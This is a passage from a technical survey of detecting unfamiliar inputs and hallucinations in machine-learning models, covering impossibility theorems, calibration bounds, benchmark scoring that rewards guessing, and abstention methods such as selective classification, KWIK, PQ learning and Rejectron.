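The results were worse for a language model trained on Multi-NLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, the detectors accepted more than 95 percent of the examples from SNLI and more than 92 percent of those from QNLI, two other data sets. Accepting the SNLI examples is not necessarily harmful, because the task is the same but with sentences from a different source, and the model may well answer correctly.

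Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training data, using the model's learned features. They assume that these features separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but training does not push a model to learn features that its task does not require. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. A distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537 on the dogs, where guessing would give 0.5. AUROC, the usual score for detectors, is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one.

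Larger models learn more features, but this has not solved the problem. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which real detectors do not have. Even with features from the largest model they tested, it scored below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photos from classes that ImageNet-1K leaves out. They call the remaining error irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might reduce it. Real detectors did worse, largely because they had no way to select the right features. Choosing the best features for a given set of unfamiliar images raised a distance-based detector's scores by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one set made detection worse on others.

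Some low scores come from mistakes in the benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used benchmark counted a class from the training data as unfamiliar. Correcting this raised a detector's score from 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to 0.911.

Developers can also train a model on examples of unfamiliar inputs. This assumes that later unfamiliar inputs will resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly flagged bottles and cans, but had trouble flagging hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

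## Can a language model detect its own false statements?

Language models produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations, even about familiar topics, so a model that could recognise unfamiliar inputs would still miss some hallucinations. Some researchers use theorems to argue that models must hallucinate. Others ask whether anyone can detect the hallucinations, which is a separate question because a model might produce many falsehoods that are easy to spot or a few that nobody can spot.

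### A truth built to contradict the model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give the most general argument that models must hallucinate. They assume a "ground truth", a computable function that gives exactly one correct output for every input, and count any other output as a hallucination. They prove that for every computable model there is a ground truth on which the model gives infinitely many wrong answers, however long it trains.

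The proof is a diagonal argument. Suppose all possible questions are numbered, and let version *k* be the model after training on the correct answers to the first *k* questions. The correct answer to question *k* is defined as some text that no version before version *k* would output. Those earlier versions depend only on the answers to earlier questions, so the definition is not circular. Each version is therefore wrong on every question it was not trained on. For example, version 10 is wrong on question 11 and every question after it.

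The ground truth plays Anna's role here, but real facts rarely do, since something like a person's birthday does not depend on what a model would say about it. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the ground truth is a different answer, so a model that always abstained would count as hallucinating constantly without asserting anything false.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues, in reply to the diagonal argument, that infinitely many errors can still be rare if the training data are good and plentiful enough. This is possible in principle because, however likely people are to ask each question, the total probability of all questions after number *k* shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. A model that has memorised the first *k* answers will therefore seldom be wrong if *k* is large enough, although *k* might have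 to be impossibly large.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a lower limit on the rate of hallucination. The limit concerns arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as birthdays or what somebody had for lunch. Suppose the training data are a random sample of true statements of this kind, and 20 percent of the sample consists of statements that appear only once. The estimated chance that the next statement from the same source would be new is then also 20 percent. This is because a statement removed at random from the sample can stand in for the next one, and it is missing from the rest of the sample exactly when it appeared only once. Alan Turing devised this method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

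A model that imitates the source well will also make new statements roughly 20 percent of the time, but it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. If someone's birthday is missing from the data, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of the model's new statements about birthdays will be false.

The requirement that the model imitate the source is a form of calibration, though not the usual one, which compares confidence with accuracy. A model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if, for any given probability, the statements it generates with that probability together make up the same share of its output as of the source. Under their bound, the hallucination rate is at least the share of statements seen once, minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely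 to be true.

A model that only repeats its training data never hallucinates, which is consistent with the bound. Such a model never makes the new statements that form 20 percent of the source, so its miscalibration is about 20 percent and the bound falls to zero.

Kalai and Vempala point out that many hallucinations need another explanation. Arithmetic follows rules, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times in the training data, so when a model invents a reference, the cause may be something like limited capacity.

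### Judging statements and producing them

In 2025 OpenAI published a more general bound by a team that included Kalai and Vempala. It links the errors a model generates to the errors it would make when classifying statements as valid or invalid.

The set of plausible statements divides into *V*, the valid ones, and *E*, the errors. The training data contain only valid statements. Half of the test examples are valid statements drawn from the training source, and half are errors drawn from *E* with equal probability. The model takes the test through its own probabilities. A statement counts as "valid" if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and as an "error" otherwise. The bound is

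error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

- The error rate is the probability that the model generates a statement from *E*.
- The misclassification rate is the share of test examples that the model's probabilities put on the wrong side of the threshold.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
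- δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often the training source produces those same statements.

One way the model can misclassify a statement is by putting an error above the threshold. It then generates that error with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|. The error appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|*E*|), so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

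Alternatively, the model can put valid statements below the threshold. Suppose these make up 20 percent of the source, and so 10 percent of the test. The model must then generate statements below the threshold with a probability of at least 20 percent minus δ. At most |*V*| of these statements are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The valid ones therefore have a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest must be errors.

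The bound also covers answers to questions, where the correction is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. Suppose 80 percent of birthday questions concern people whose birthdays the model has learned perfectly, and 20 percent concern people missing from its training data. For the missing people, valid and invalid examples both show what looks like a random date, so the model misclassifies half of them on average, or 10 percent of the whole test. The bound doubles this to 20 percent, then subtracts the correction. Each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The model therefore answers at least about 19.5 percent of the questions wrongly, less δ.

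In practice nobody has a list of the missing people, but the share of facts seen once can again serve as an estimate. Using this estimate adds a correction for sampling error of about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and half a point with a billion. OpenAI's team also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly above the share of facts seen once, so the bound cannot be much higher.

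The bound implies that generating valid text is at least as hard as judging whether text is valid, whereas in the consistent reasoning paradox, judging an answer can be harder than finding one. The two results are compatible because a solver needs only one correct answer, while a model that imitates its source has to cover the full range of text the source produces.

A model's design can also cause misclassification, even when no facts are missing. Trigram models, an older kind of language model, predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model predicts from "out of" alone. If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong half the time on average, however much data it has. A model that uses more of the sentence can easily avoid the mistake. Kalai and colleagues likewise contrast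 one-off details with recurring patterns such as grammar, which do not make errors unavoidable.

### Do all models have to hallucinate?

OpenAI's team conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which are language models that have been pretrained on text but not trained further. To show that other models can avoid them, they describe a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers to answer what it can, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but δ is large because its output is nothing like ordinary text.

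Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model generated statements above the threshold too often, lowering all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its training score, so training pushes the model to do this. A base model that has not finished learning this adjustment could still have a large δ, so strictly speaking, good imitation of the source, rather than pretraining itself, forces hallucinations. Further training can reward other behaviour. For example, GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

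An honest model can still be well calibrated in the usual sense. As in Maria Keller's case, it can be calibrated about a birthday it does not know and still decline to name a date. However, its output then no longer resembles a source in which people confidently state birthdays.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested Kalai and Vempala's bound on models whose training data they controlled. They first used very simple models that predict each word from the one before, trained on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Miscalibration also rose, so the bound allowed the hallucination rate to stay far below the share of facts seen once.

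They then trained small transformers on invented biographies and deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating some examples. When about 28 percent of facts appeared only once, repeating 5 percent of the biographies ten times late in training cut one model's hallucination rate by roughly 40 percent. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 percent.

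The repetition worked by making the model produce well-learned facts more often. This is useful when a model writes freely, but it gives the model no information about a person whose birthday it never saw. When Miao and Kearns asked the model for particular facts, its accuracy stayed about the same as before the repetition, whereas ordinary training continued to improve it. They also warn that a model may mention the repeated facts too often.

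### Saying something new

Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination by giving up some calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's setting a model can eliminate hallucination this way only by never generating a statement outside its training data. They call the probability that a model generates such a statement its innovation rate. If the training data are all true, every hallucination is an innovation. Nearly every innovation is also a hallucination, because only a few of the unseen statements are true and the model has no basis for picking them out.

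For example, suppose there are at least a thousand unseen statements for every true one. Das and Srivastava's theorem then gives a 95 percent probability that at least 98 percent of the model's new statements, weighted by how often it generates them, are false. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and for any amount of training data.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption fails for arithmetic, where a rule separates true sums from false ones. In this framework, a "fact" is anything the source of the training data could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating if it says something true that Wikipedia would never contain.

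Das and Srivastava also tested a case where their assumption does not hold. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews, and had people and language models judge whether the generated texts could be reviews. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. But such simple models often produce garbled text, and a text can look like a review without being true, so the experiment provides little evidence about falsehoods from current models. They suggest that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination without ending innovation.

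### Grading that rewards guessing

If later training can teach a model to abstain, hallucinations after that training need a further explanation. OpenAI's team attributed much of the problem to benchmarks. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that has any chance of being right, by its own estimate, should expect a higher score from guessing than from abstaining. This holds even for guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth might score "I don't know" below a fairly good answer containing a hallucination.

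Searching the web does not remove the incentive, because guessing still pays whenever the search finds nothing.

They propose that each question state a confidence target *t*, along with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, answering earns on average

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *q* is above *t*. With a target of 90 percent, a wrong answer costs nine points. The net score in Artificial Analysis' benchmark, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer, corresponds to a target of 50 percent.

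Stating the target lets a single model adjust its caution and perform best at every target. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model that abstains more often will do better under some penalties and one that guesses more often will do better under others. OpenAI's team want the main benchmarks to state the target, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if guessing still raises their other scores.

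This argument about incentives does not prove that they cause any particular model to hallucinate. Developers can also resist them, and Gemini 4 Carbon's tendency to abstain on Artificial Analysis' questions suggests that some do. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. But a model can follow an instruction such as "answer only if you are more than 90 percent confident" only if it can tell which of its answers are likely to be false.

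### Detecting falsehoods from true examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector could learn to identify a language model that makes false statements, using only true statements as examples. The detector is given a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, but isn't told which world is real. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and each one eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would ever make a given statement. After each example, it outputs a verdict on whether the model ever makes a false statement.

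The detector succeeds "in the limit" if its announcements are always right from some point on. It can be wrong any finite number of times before that, and it doesn't have to detect that it has reached that point.

For some lists of worlds, no detector succeeds. Let statement *n* be "a tower of *n* blocks can stand". In one world, towers of every height can stand, so the true statements are all the natural numbers. In each of the other worlds there is a tallest possible tower, so the true statements are the numbers from 1 to some *n*. E. Mark Gold used a collection of this kind in 1967 to show the limits of learning a language from correct sentences alone. Now take a model that claims that every tower can stand. It says nothing false in the world without a limit, but it says false things in all the others. We can defeat any detector as follows:

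1. Give it statement 1 again and again. If this went on forever, the real world would be the one where only a single block can stand. A successful detector must therefore announce at some point that the model says false things.
2. When it does, give it statement 2 again and again. If this went on forever, the tallest tower would have two blocks, so the detector must make the same announcement again.
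3. Continue with statement 3, then statement 4, and so on.

If the detector ever fails to announce that the model says something false, it is wrong in the world where the tallest tower has that many blocks. If it always makes the announcement, the examples eventually include every number, so the real world is the one with no limit on height. The model says nothing false in that world, but the detector keeps announcing that it does and never settles on the right answer.

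More computing power does not help, because at every stage the examples seen so far fit both the world without a limit and infinitely many worlds with a limit.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for a list of possible worlds exactly when a learner could identify the real world in the limit from the same examples. One direction is simple, because a learner that can identify the real world can compare the model's statements with it, checking more of them at each step.

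For the other direction, suppose we have a working detector. For each candidate world, we can give the detector the statements that are true in that world as if they were a model's output. We then choose the first candidate that fits all the examples and that the detector does not flag as containing falsehoods. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that omits a statement that is actually true, and the detector eventually rules out those that include all the true statements along with some false ones.

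Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 when identification is possible. Roughly speaking, each candidate must contain a finite set of examples that no smaller candidate inside it also contains. The world without a limit on towers has no such set. If the candidates are instead the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the smallest number among the examples eventually identifies the right one, so detection is possible. (Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly present this collection as an impossible case.)

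Producing true statements can be easier than detecting false ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that if every candidate set of true statements is infinite, an algorithm can learn in the limit to generate new true statements. It does not have to identify which set describes the real world, because it can keep to safe statements.

### Adding false examples

The obstacle disappears if the detector also receives false statements, labelled as false. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection in the limit is then possible for every countable list of worlds, meaning every list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The detector checks whether the model would make any of the statements labelled false so far. If the model would make a false statement, that statement will eventually appear with its label. In the tower example, the single label "a tower of 51 blocks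 cannot stand" is enough to show that the model makes false statements.

The detector now reports that the model makes false statements only after finding one, so that report is always correct. Any report that the model makes none is provisional, because the next label may show that it does.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. The support is rather thin, because the theorem assumes that every possible statement eventually arrives with a correct label, and the detector only finds falsehoods that are already on the list of labelled statements. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs before it can recognise new falsehoods, and what happens if some labels are wrong.

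### What the theorem leaves open for real detectors

As with logical inductors, a detector that succeeds in the limit is not guaranteed to succeed by any particular time. Even after a billion labelled examples, it may still be wrong, and its user cannot tell. The positive result is therefore weak, while the impossibility result is strong because it holds even for a detector with unlimited time. But the impossibility result requires an infinite list of possible worlds. If statements have a maximum length, the list is finite, and a detector can eventually succeed by rejecting every statement it has not yet seen, as with unfamiliar inputs. For ordinary language, this would take far too long.

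The theorem also concerns a model's entire output, whereas users already know that current language models sometimes say false things and want to know which statements are false. For any single statement, a trivial detector succeeds in the limit in every possible world by calling the statement false until it appears among the true examples, and true from then on. This works even for towers, but it is useless in practice because the detector calls every true statement false until somebody confirms it. A useful theorem about single statements would have to limit how long the detector may take or how often it may be wrong.

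In the setting Karbasi and colleagues study, a model that makes one false statement in a billion gets the same verdict as one that is nearly always wrong. They suggest asking instead whether the share of false statements is above some threshold.

This setting also leaves out prompts and treats the model as a set of statements, although a reply such as "Yes, in 1987" is true or false only in relation to a question. Treating each question and its answer as one statement would solve this, and Karbasi and colleagues expect their results to extend to prompts. But a prompt can also help a detector. If a user asks for a summary of a document, the detector can compare the summary with the document and doesn't need a list of possible worlds.

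Real detectors can also use information about the model that the theorem leaves out. SelfCheckGPT compares several answers to the same question, because invented details tend to vary. When OpenAI's team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The detector in the theorem can find out whether a model would ever give a particular date, but not how often. Other researchers have trained detectors on a model's internal activity while it processes sentences labelled true or false. Neither approach is guaranteed to work. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time, in which case comparing its answers would not reveal the error.

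### Confidence that the parts do not support

The title of another paper seems to rule out any remedy. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a model as a collection of components that each hold part of its knowledge and compete to influence the answer. The current version lists four properties that an ideal answer would have:

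- It truthfully reports what the components know.
- It is no more confident than their knowledge justifies.
- It draws on every relevant component.
- It is the best answer that their combined knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves in three mathematical settings that these properties, or the accounting of confidence behind them, can conflict. In one setting, the conflict arises when the components compete over a fact they all hold. In another, it arises when they give different probabilities to what actually happened. In the third, which concerns how a transformer adds up its components' contributions, the result depends on how one divides the network into components. Karpowicz states that this is "not a proof that every model or every query must fail".

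It also defines hallucination unusually, as excess confidence relative to the network's components, so a correct answer can count as a hallucination. Suppose two components each favour "yes" with a probability of 80 percent, and the network adds their contributions in the way transformers do. The combined probability is 94 percent. This is correct if the components rely on independent evidence and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, but too high if both rely on the same evidence. Someone who treated the two components as one would find no excess, although the model's output would be the same. Karpowicz describes the excess as a matter of bookkeeping that cannot by itself show whether an answer is false.

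The paper also distinguishes whether an answer is true from whether the evidence supports it. No signal inside a model can certify the truth of its answers in every case, but a checker with outside evidence can sometimes establish that an answer does not go beyond what that evidence implies. If a town's records give the wrong date for Maria Keller's birth, this check will accept the wrong date and reject the correct one.

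## What does permission to say "I don't know" buy, and at what cost?

A model that never saw Maria Keller's birthday can avoid a false answer by abstaining, but that doesn't help the person who asked. Whether it should abstain depends on how much worse a wrong answer would be than no answer. C. K. Chow worked out the best policy for when to abstain in the 1950s, while studying machines that recognise printed characters.

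### Putting a price on abstaining

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, a smaller amount α for abstaining, and zero for a right answer. If the system's best answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected penalty for giving it is 1 − *q*. The system should therefore answer when 1 − *q* is below α and otherwise abstain. With α = 0.1, it should answer only if it is more than 90 percent sure. OpenAI's team proposed the same rule for benchmarks, with a confidence target *t* = 1 − α.

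Chow's rule requires someone to know *q*. Calibrated confidence can replace *q*, but how much the system then gains by abstaining depends on discrimination, its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With α = 0.1, the model that gets seven in ten questions right and always states 70 percent confidence abstains every time. Its average penalty is 0.1 per question, compared with 0.3 if it answered everything. If it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it would abstain on only three questions in ten, and the average penalty would fall to 0.03.

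A hospital may be unable to put a number on the harm of a missed diagnosis. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative that doesn't need this number. The user sets a limit on the error rate among the questions the system answers, and the system answers as many as it can within that limit. The share of questions it answers is its coverage.

### Answering only where every consistent rule agrees

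El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, ask how often a system can answer if it must never answer wrongly. They assume a known class of possible rules, one of which labels every input correctly. The system keeps every rule that fits its training examples, answers a new question only if these rules all agree, and abstains otherwise. The correct rule is always among those it keeps, so every answer is right.

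Suppose a material melts above some unknown temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and the training data record whether it was solid or liquid at *n* random temperatures. If the highest temperature at which it was solid is 61.9 degrees and the lowest at which it was liquid is 62.1, the system abstains between them and answers everywhere else. On average, the nearest example on each side of the melting point is about 1/*n* of the range away, so the abstention zone covers about 2/*n* of the range. With 1,000 examples, the system abstains on about 0.2 percent of new inputs. An ordinary learner would pick a cut-off in the same zone and get some of those inputs wrong, so the system gives up very few correct answers in exchange for certainty. The zone is also easy to find, unlike the "I don't know" function in Bastounis and colleagues' dosage example.

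No method that guarantees zero errors can answer more questions than this one. When two rules fit the training data but disagree on a question, either rule could be true, so any answer could be wrong.

Certainty can be much more expensive in other classes. For a finite class of rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the share of inputs on which the system abstains is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

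(0.69 × number of rules + ln(1/δ)) / number of examples.

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the limit is about 7 percent at 95 percent confidence. The corresponding limit on an ordinary learner's error rate is about 0.1 percent, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules instead of the number itself. The difference is real for some classes of rules. For example, if each rule labels one input "yes" and all the others "no", each "no" in the training data eliminates only one rule.

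With some infinite classes of rules, the system always abstains, however many examples it has seen. Suppose two curves in a plane are shaped like ")" and "(", with every point on the left curve labelled "no" and every point on the right curve labelled "yes". The possible rules are all the straight lines that divide the plane. A new point on the right curve lies slightly closer to the left curve than the straight segment between its neighbours in the training data. One line can therefore separate it from all the "yes" examples, while another keeps it with them. The same is true of every new point on either curve, so the system never answers. An ordinary learner would get nearly all of these points right. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the system does much better with straight lines if the data form a few bell-shaped clusters.

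### If the true rule is missing

The guarantee holds only if the true rule is in the class. Suppose the material also turns liquid between 30.0 and 30.1 degrees, which no single melting point can explain. Until a training example falls in that band, the system will confidently and wrongly answer "solid" there. Once one does, no rule in the class fits the data, which at least reveals the problem.

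This assumption also lets the method avoid Vovk's theorem, whose proof needs a world in which only patients like Ben are an exception. Either the class excludes that world or the system abstains on Ben. Adding rules to the class makes it safer to assume that the true one is among them, but it also increases the number of cases on which they disagree. A class broad enough to cover everything people ask a language model would probably contain rules that disagree about almost every new question.

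El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop the assumption that some rule in the class is perfect. Under certain conditions on the class and the data, a system can still give the same answers as the best rule whenever it answers, including that rule's mistakes, and it abstains less and less as the data grow.

### Knowing what it knows

The melting-point system rarely abstains because training and test temperatures come from the same source. Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh removed this assumption in 2008 with a framework called "knows what it knows", or KWIK. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an opponent may choose each one. The system must either answer correctly or abstain, and after abstaining it learns the answer. Its score is the total number of abstentions. In problems that involve chance, its answers need only be accurate to within a chosen margin, with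 high probability.

A supermarket till that has to work out the prices of 50 products needs to abstain at most 50 times, whatever order the baskets come in. It is told a basket's total price only when it abstains. If a new basket is a combination of earlier ones, such as twice Monday's basket minus Tuesday's, the till can calculate the total. Otherwise it abstains and is told the total, which the earlier baskets did not determine.

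If the totals contain random errors, the till also has to check whether it has enough data. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) gives a test for such problems. The system adds arbitrary invented data and checks how far this could distort its prediction. If the distortion could be large, the real data are not enough to determine the answer, and the system abstains.

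The system also needs to abstain only a few times when one of *K* candidate rules is right. It abstains only when the remaining candidates disagree, and the answer then eliminates at least one of them, so it abstains at most *K* − 1 times. For *K* candidate probability models, *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a limit on abstentions proportional to (*K*/ε²) ln(*K*/δ), where ε is the error allowed in the forecasts and δ is the chance of failure.

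The number of possible rules can be enormous. Suppose a lock has *n* switches and opens for exactly one setting. The system sees one setting at a time and has to say whether it opens the lock or abstain. Each failure eliminates only one setting, so the system may need 2ⁿ − 1 examples before it can be sure (*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, 2015). With 30 switches, that is more than a billion abstentions, whereas a system that always said "no" would make only one mistake.

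Allowing even one error can therefore prevent a billion abstentions. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the extreme case in which the penalty is infinite for an error and finite for abstaining. The paper reports that Sayedi and colleagues relaxed KWIK in 2010 by allowing a fixed number of errors.

Under KWIK, a system also cannot learn the melting point if temperatures can be any real number. An opponent can always choose the next temperature from inside the abstention zone, which shrinks but never disappears, so the abstentions never end. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) notes that KWIK treats abstaining as temporary, and studies systems that may keep abstaining indefinitely on data that no rule fits perfectly.

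### PQ learning

Developers often have a batch of new inputs before they have any of the answers. A hospital with a model trained on lung scans from before 2019, for example, might have thousands of scans from 2020 that no doctor has labelled. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) show how a system can use such a batch to decide where to abstain. They place no restrictions on the training source, P, or the new source, Q, but they assume that a given scan has the same correct label in both and that the true rule belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension.

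A PQ learner must answer only a small share of inputs from Q wrongly and abstain on only a small share of inputs from P. Nobody can guarantee few abstentions on Q, because all the new scans might show an unknown disease. But if replacing 10 percent of the inputs from P would produce Q, the system's abstention rate is at most 10 percentage points higher on Q than on P.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

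1. Train a classifier *h* that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with *h* on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the new inputs, abstain from now on wherever they disagree.
4. Repeat the search among the inputs that the system still answers, and stop when no classifier disagrees with *h* on more than a share ε.

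Each round removes more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the search stops, *h* can be wrong on at most a share ε of the batch, because the true rule also fits all the training examples and the search would otherwise have found it or a classifier that disagreed with *h* even more. The system rarely abstains on familiar inputs because it never abstains on a training example, and an abstention zone built from so few classifiers is unlikely to cover much of P without containing a training example.

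These guarantees hold even if an attacker studies *h* before choosing the new inputs. A spammer who finds one image that gets past a filter can send it a thousand times, and a method that decides where to abstain without looking at the new inputs will miss every copy. Rejectron looks at the new inputs, so it can detect that many of them fall where the training data do not determine the answer.

Access to the new inputs also removes one obstacle to recognising unfamiliar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri's secret number left no trace in the training data, but it would appear repeatedly in a batch of new inputs. Rejectron also has an easier task than a detector, because it need not flag an unfamiliar input if all the consistent rules agree about it.

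### What PQ learning costs

With *n* labelled examples, *n* new inputs and a class of VC dimension *d*, the error and abstention rates in PQ learning both shrink roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), while the error rate in ordinary learning shrinks roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*. For a million examples and *d* = 10, Goldwasser and colleagues' formula guarantees at most about 7 percent errors and 3.4 percent abstentions on familiar inputs. A standard bound for ordinary learning from a single source gives an error rate of about 0.03 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no PQ learner can improve on √(*d*/*n*) in general, except by constant and logarithmic factors.

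The guarantee is still an average over the new inputs, so a system can meet it and get every scan of a rare disease wrong. The system also needs the whole batch before it can decide where to abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a filter could answer immediately and run the algorithm every night to flag doubtful cases for inspection. They warn against using PQ learning where it would abstain more often for some groups of people than for others, as with a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned faces, and recommend collecting more diverse data instead.

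Assigning a fixed loss α to each abstention, as Chow did, restores the faster rate. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) consider every rule that fits the training data and choose abstentions to minimise the highest loss that could result if any one of them were correct. The average loss is at most α times the distance between the two sources, plus a term of order *d*/*n*, up to a logarithmic factor. If 10 percent of the inputs have changed and an abstention counts a tenth as much as an error, the first term is 0.01. With a million examples and *d* = 10, the second adds only about 0.0004. This does not contradict the earlier limit, because PQ learning restricts abstentions on familiar inputs even if hardly any of them appear in the new batch, whereas Kalai and Kanade count only losses on inputs the system receives.

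### Rejecting the whole batch

Rejectron repeatedly has to find which classifier in a class best fits a set of labelled examples, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) gives faster algorithms by letting the system reject the entire batch of new inputs. If the system accepts, its error rate on the new source must be low. If the new inputs come from the same source as the training data, it must accept. Both conditions must hold with high probability.

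One of their methods compares simple statistics of the two sources, such as the average of each feature and of each product of two or three features. It rejects the batch if any of these differ noticeably. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses it to label the new inputs. This works for several standard classes of rules because polynomials can closely approximate those rules from above and below, so the error can't grow much when the statistics match.

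A system can therefore certify its accuracy on unlabelled data from a new source, which Garg and colleagues showed is impossible without assumptions. This result assumes that the correct labels have not changed, that a rule in a known class fits both sources well, and that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. The flu outbreak at the second clinic would break the first assumption, because it changes how likely a patient with a fever is to have flu.

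The extra demand can make learning much slower. With *d* features, ordinary algorithms can learn some classes in time that grows roughly as 2 to the power √*d*, while any algorithm that meets Klivans and colleagues' conditions needs time that grows as 2 to a power proportional to *d*.

Their statistical test may also reject a whole batch because of a tiny change. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) presents versions that accept small changes, and the first reasonably fast PQ learners for several standard classes. These learners remove groups of new inputs with unusually extreme statistics instead of rejecting everything. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends whole-batch testing to simple neural networks. Its algorithm is fast for networks with one hidden layer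 of a common type, but the running time can grow very quickly with more layers, and a language model has dozens of layers.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) made PQ learning much faster for rules such as "fever and cough, or rash and no allergy". Earlier filters compared the new inputs with the training inputs as a whole. The new one first trains a classifier, then makes the comparison separately for inputs the classifier labels "yes" and those it labels "no". When the filter finds a region with far more of the new inputs than the training data would predict, it abstains there and repeats the search. For a rule with *s* parts and *d* features, the running time is a power of *d*, and the new method reduces the exponent from about √*s* to one proportional to (log *s*)². This nearly matches the best known running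 times for ordinary learning, but the method requires every combination of features to be equally likely in training.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

In a task with many steps, one mistake can lead an agent into situations it has never seen. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers an agent that learns by imitating an expert. The agent has recordings of what the expert saw and did while driving in one city, but only dashcam footage, without the steering, from a second city.

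Running Rejectron separately at each step would multiply the number of recordings needed by the square of the number of steps, a factor of 10,000 for a task of 100 steps. SeqRejectron instead follows one policy that fits the recordings and compares it with a small set of others that also fit. It stops as soon as any of the others would act differently.

A small set is enough because policies drawn at random from the same pool are all equally likely to be the first to disagree with the agent. If someone draws 20 of these policies, the chance that one more would disagree earlier than all 20 is at most 1 in 21. The number of policies to compare therefore does not depend on the length of the task. The number of recordings does not depend on it either, if the total loss over a run has a fixed limit. These results are for experts who always act the same way in the same situation. Imitating an expert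 who acts partly at random can take many more recordings.

The guarantee covers only losses incurred before the agent stops. This is reasonable for a car that can pull over safely, but less so for one that has to stop in the fast lane of a motorway.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

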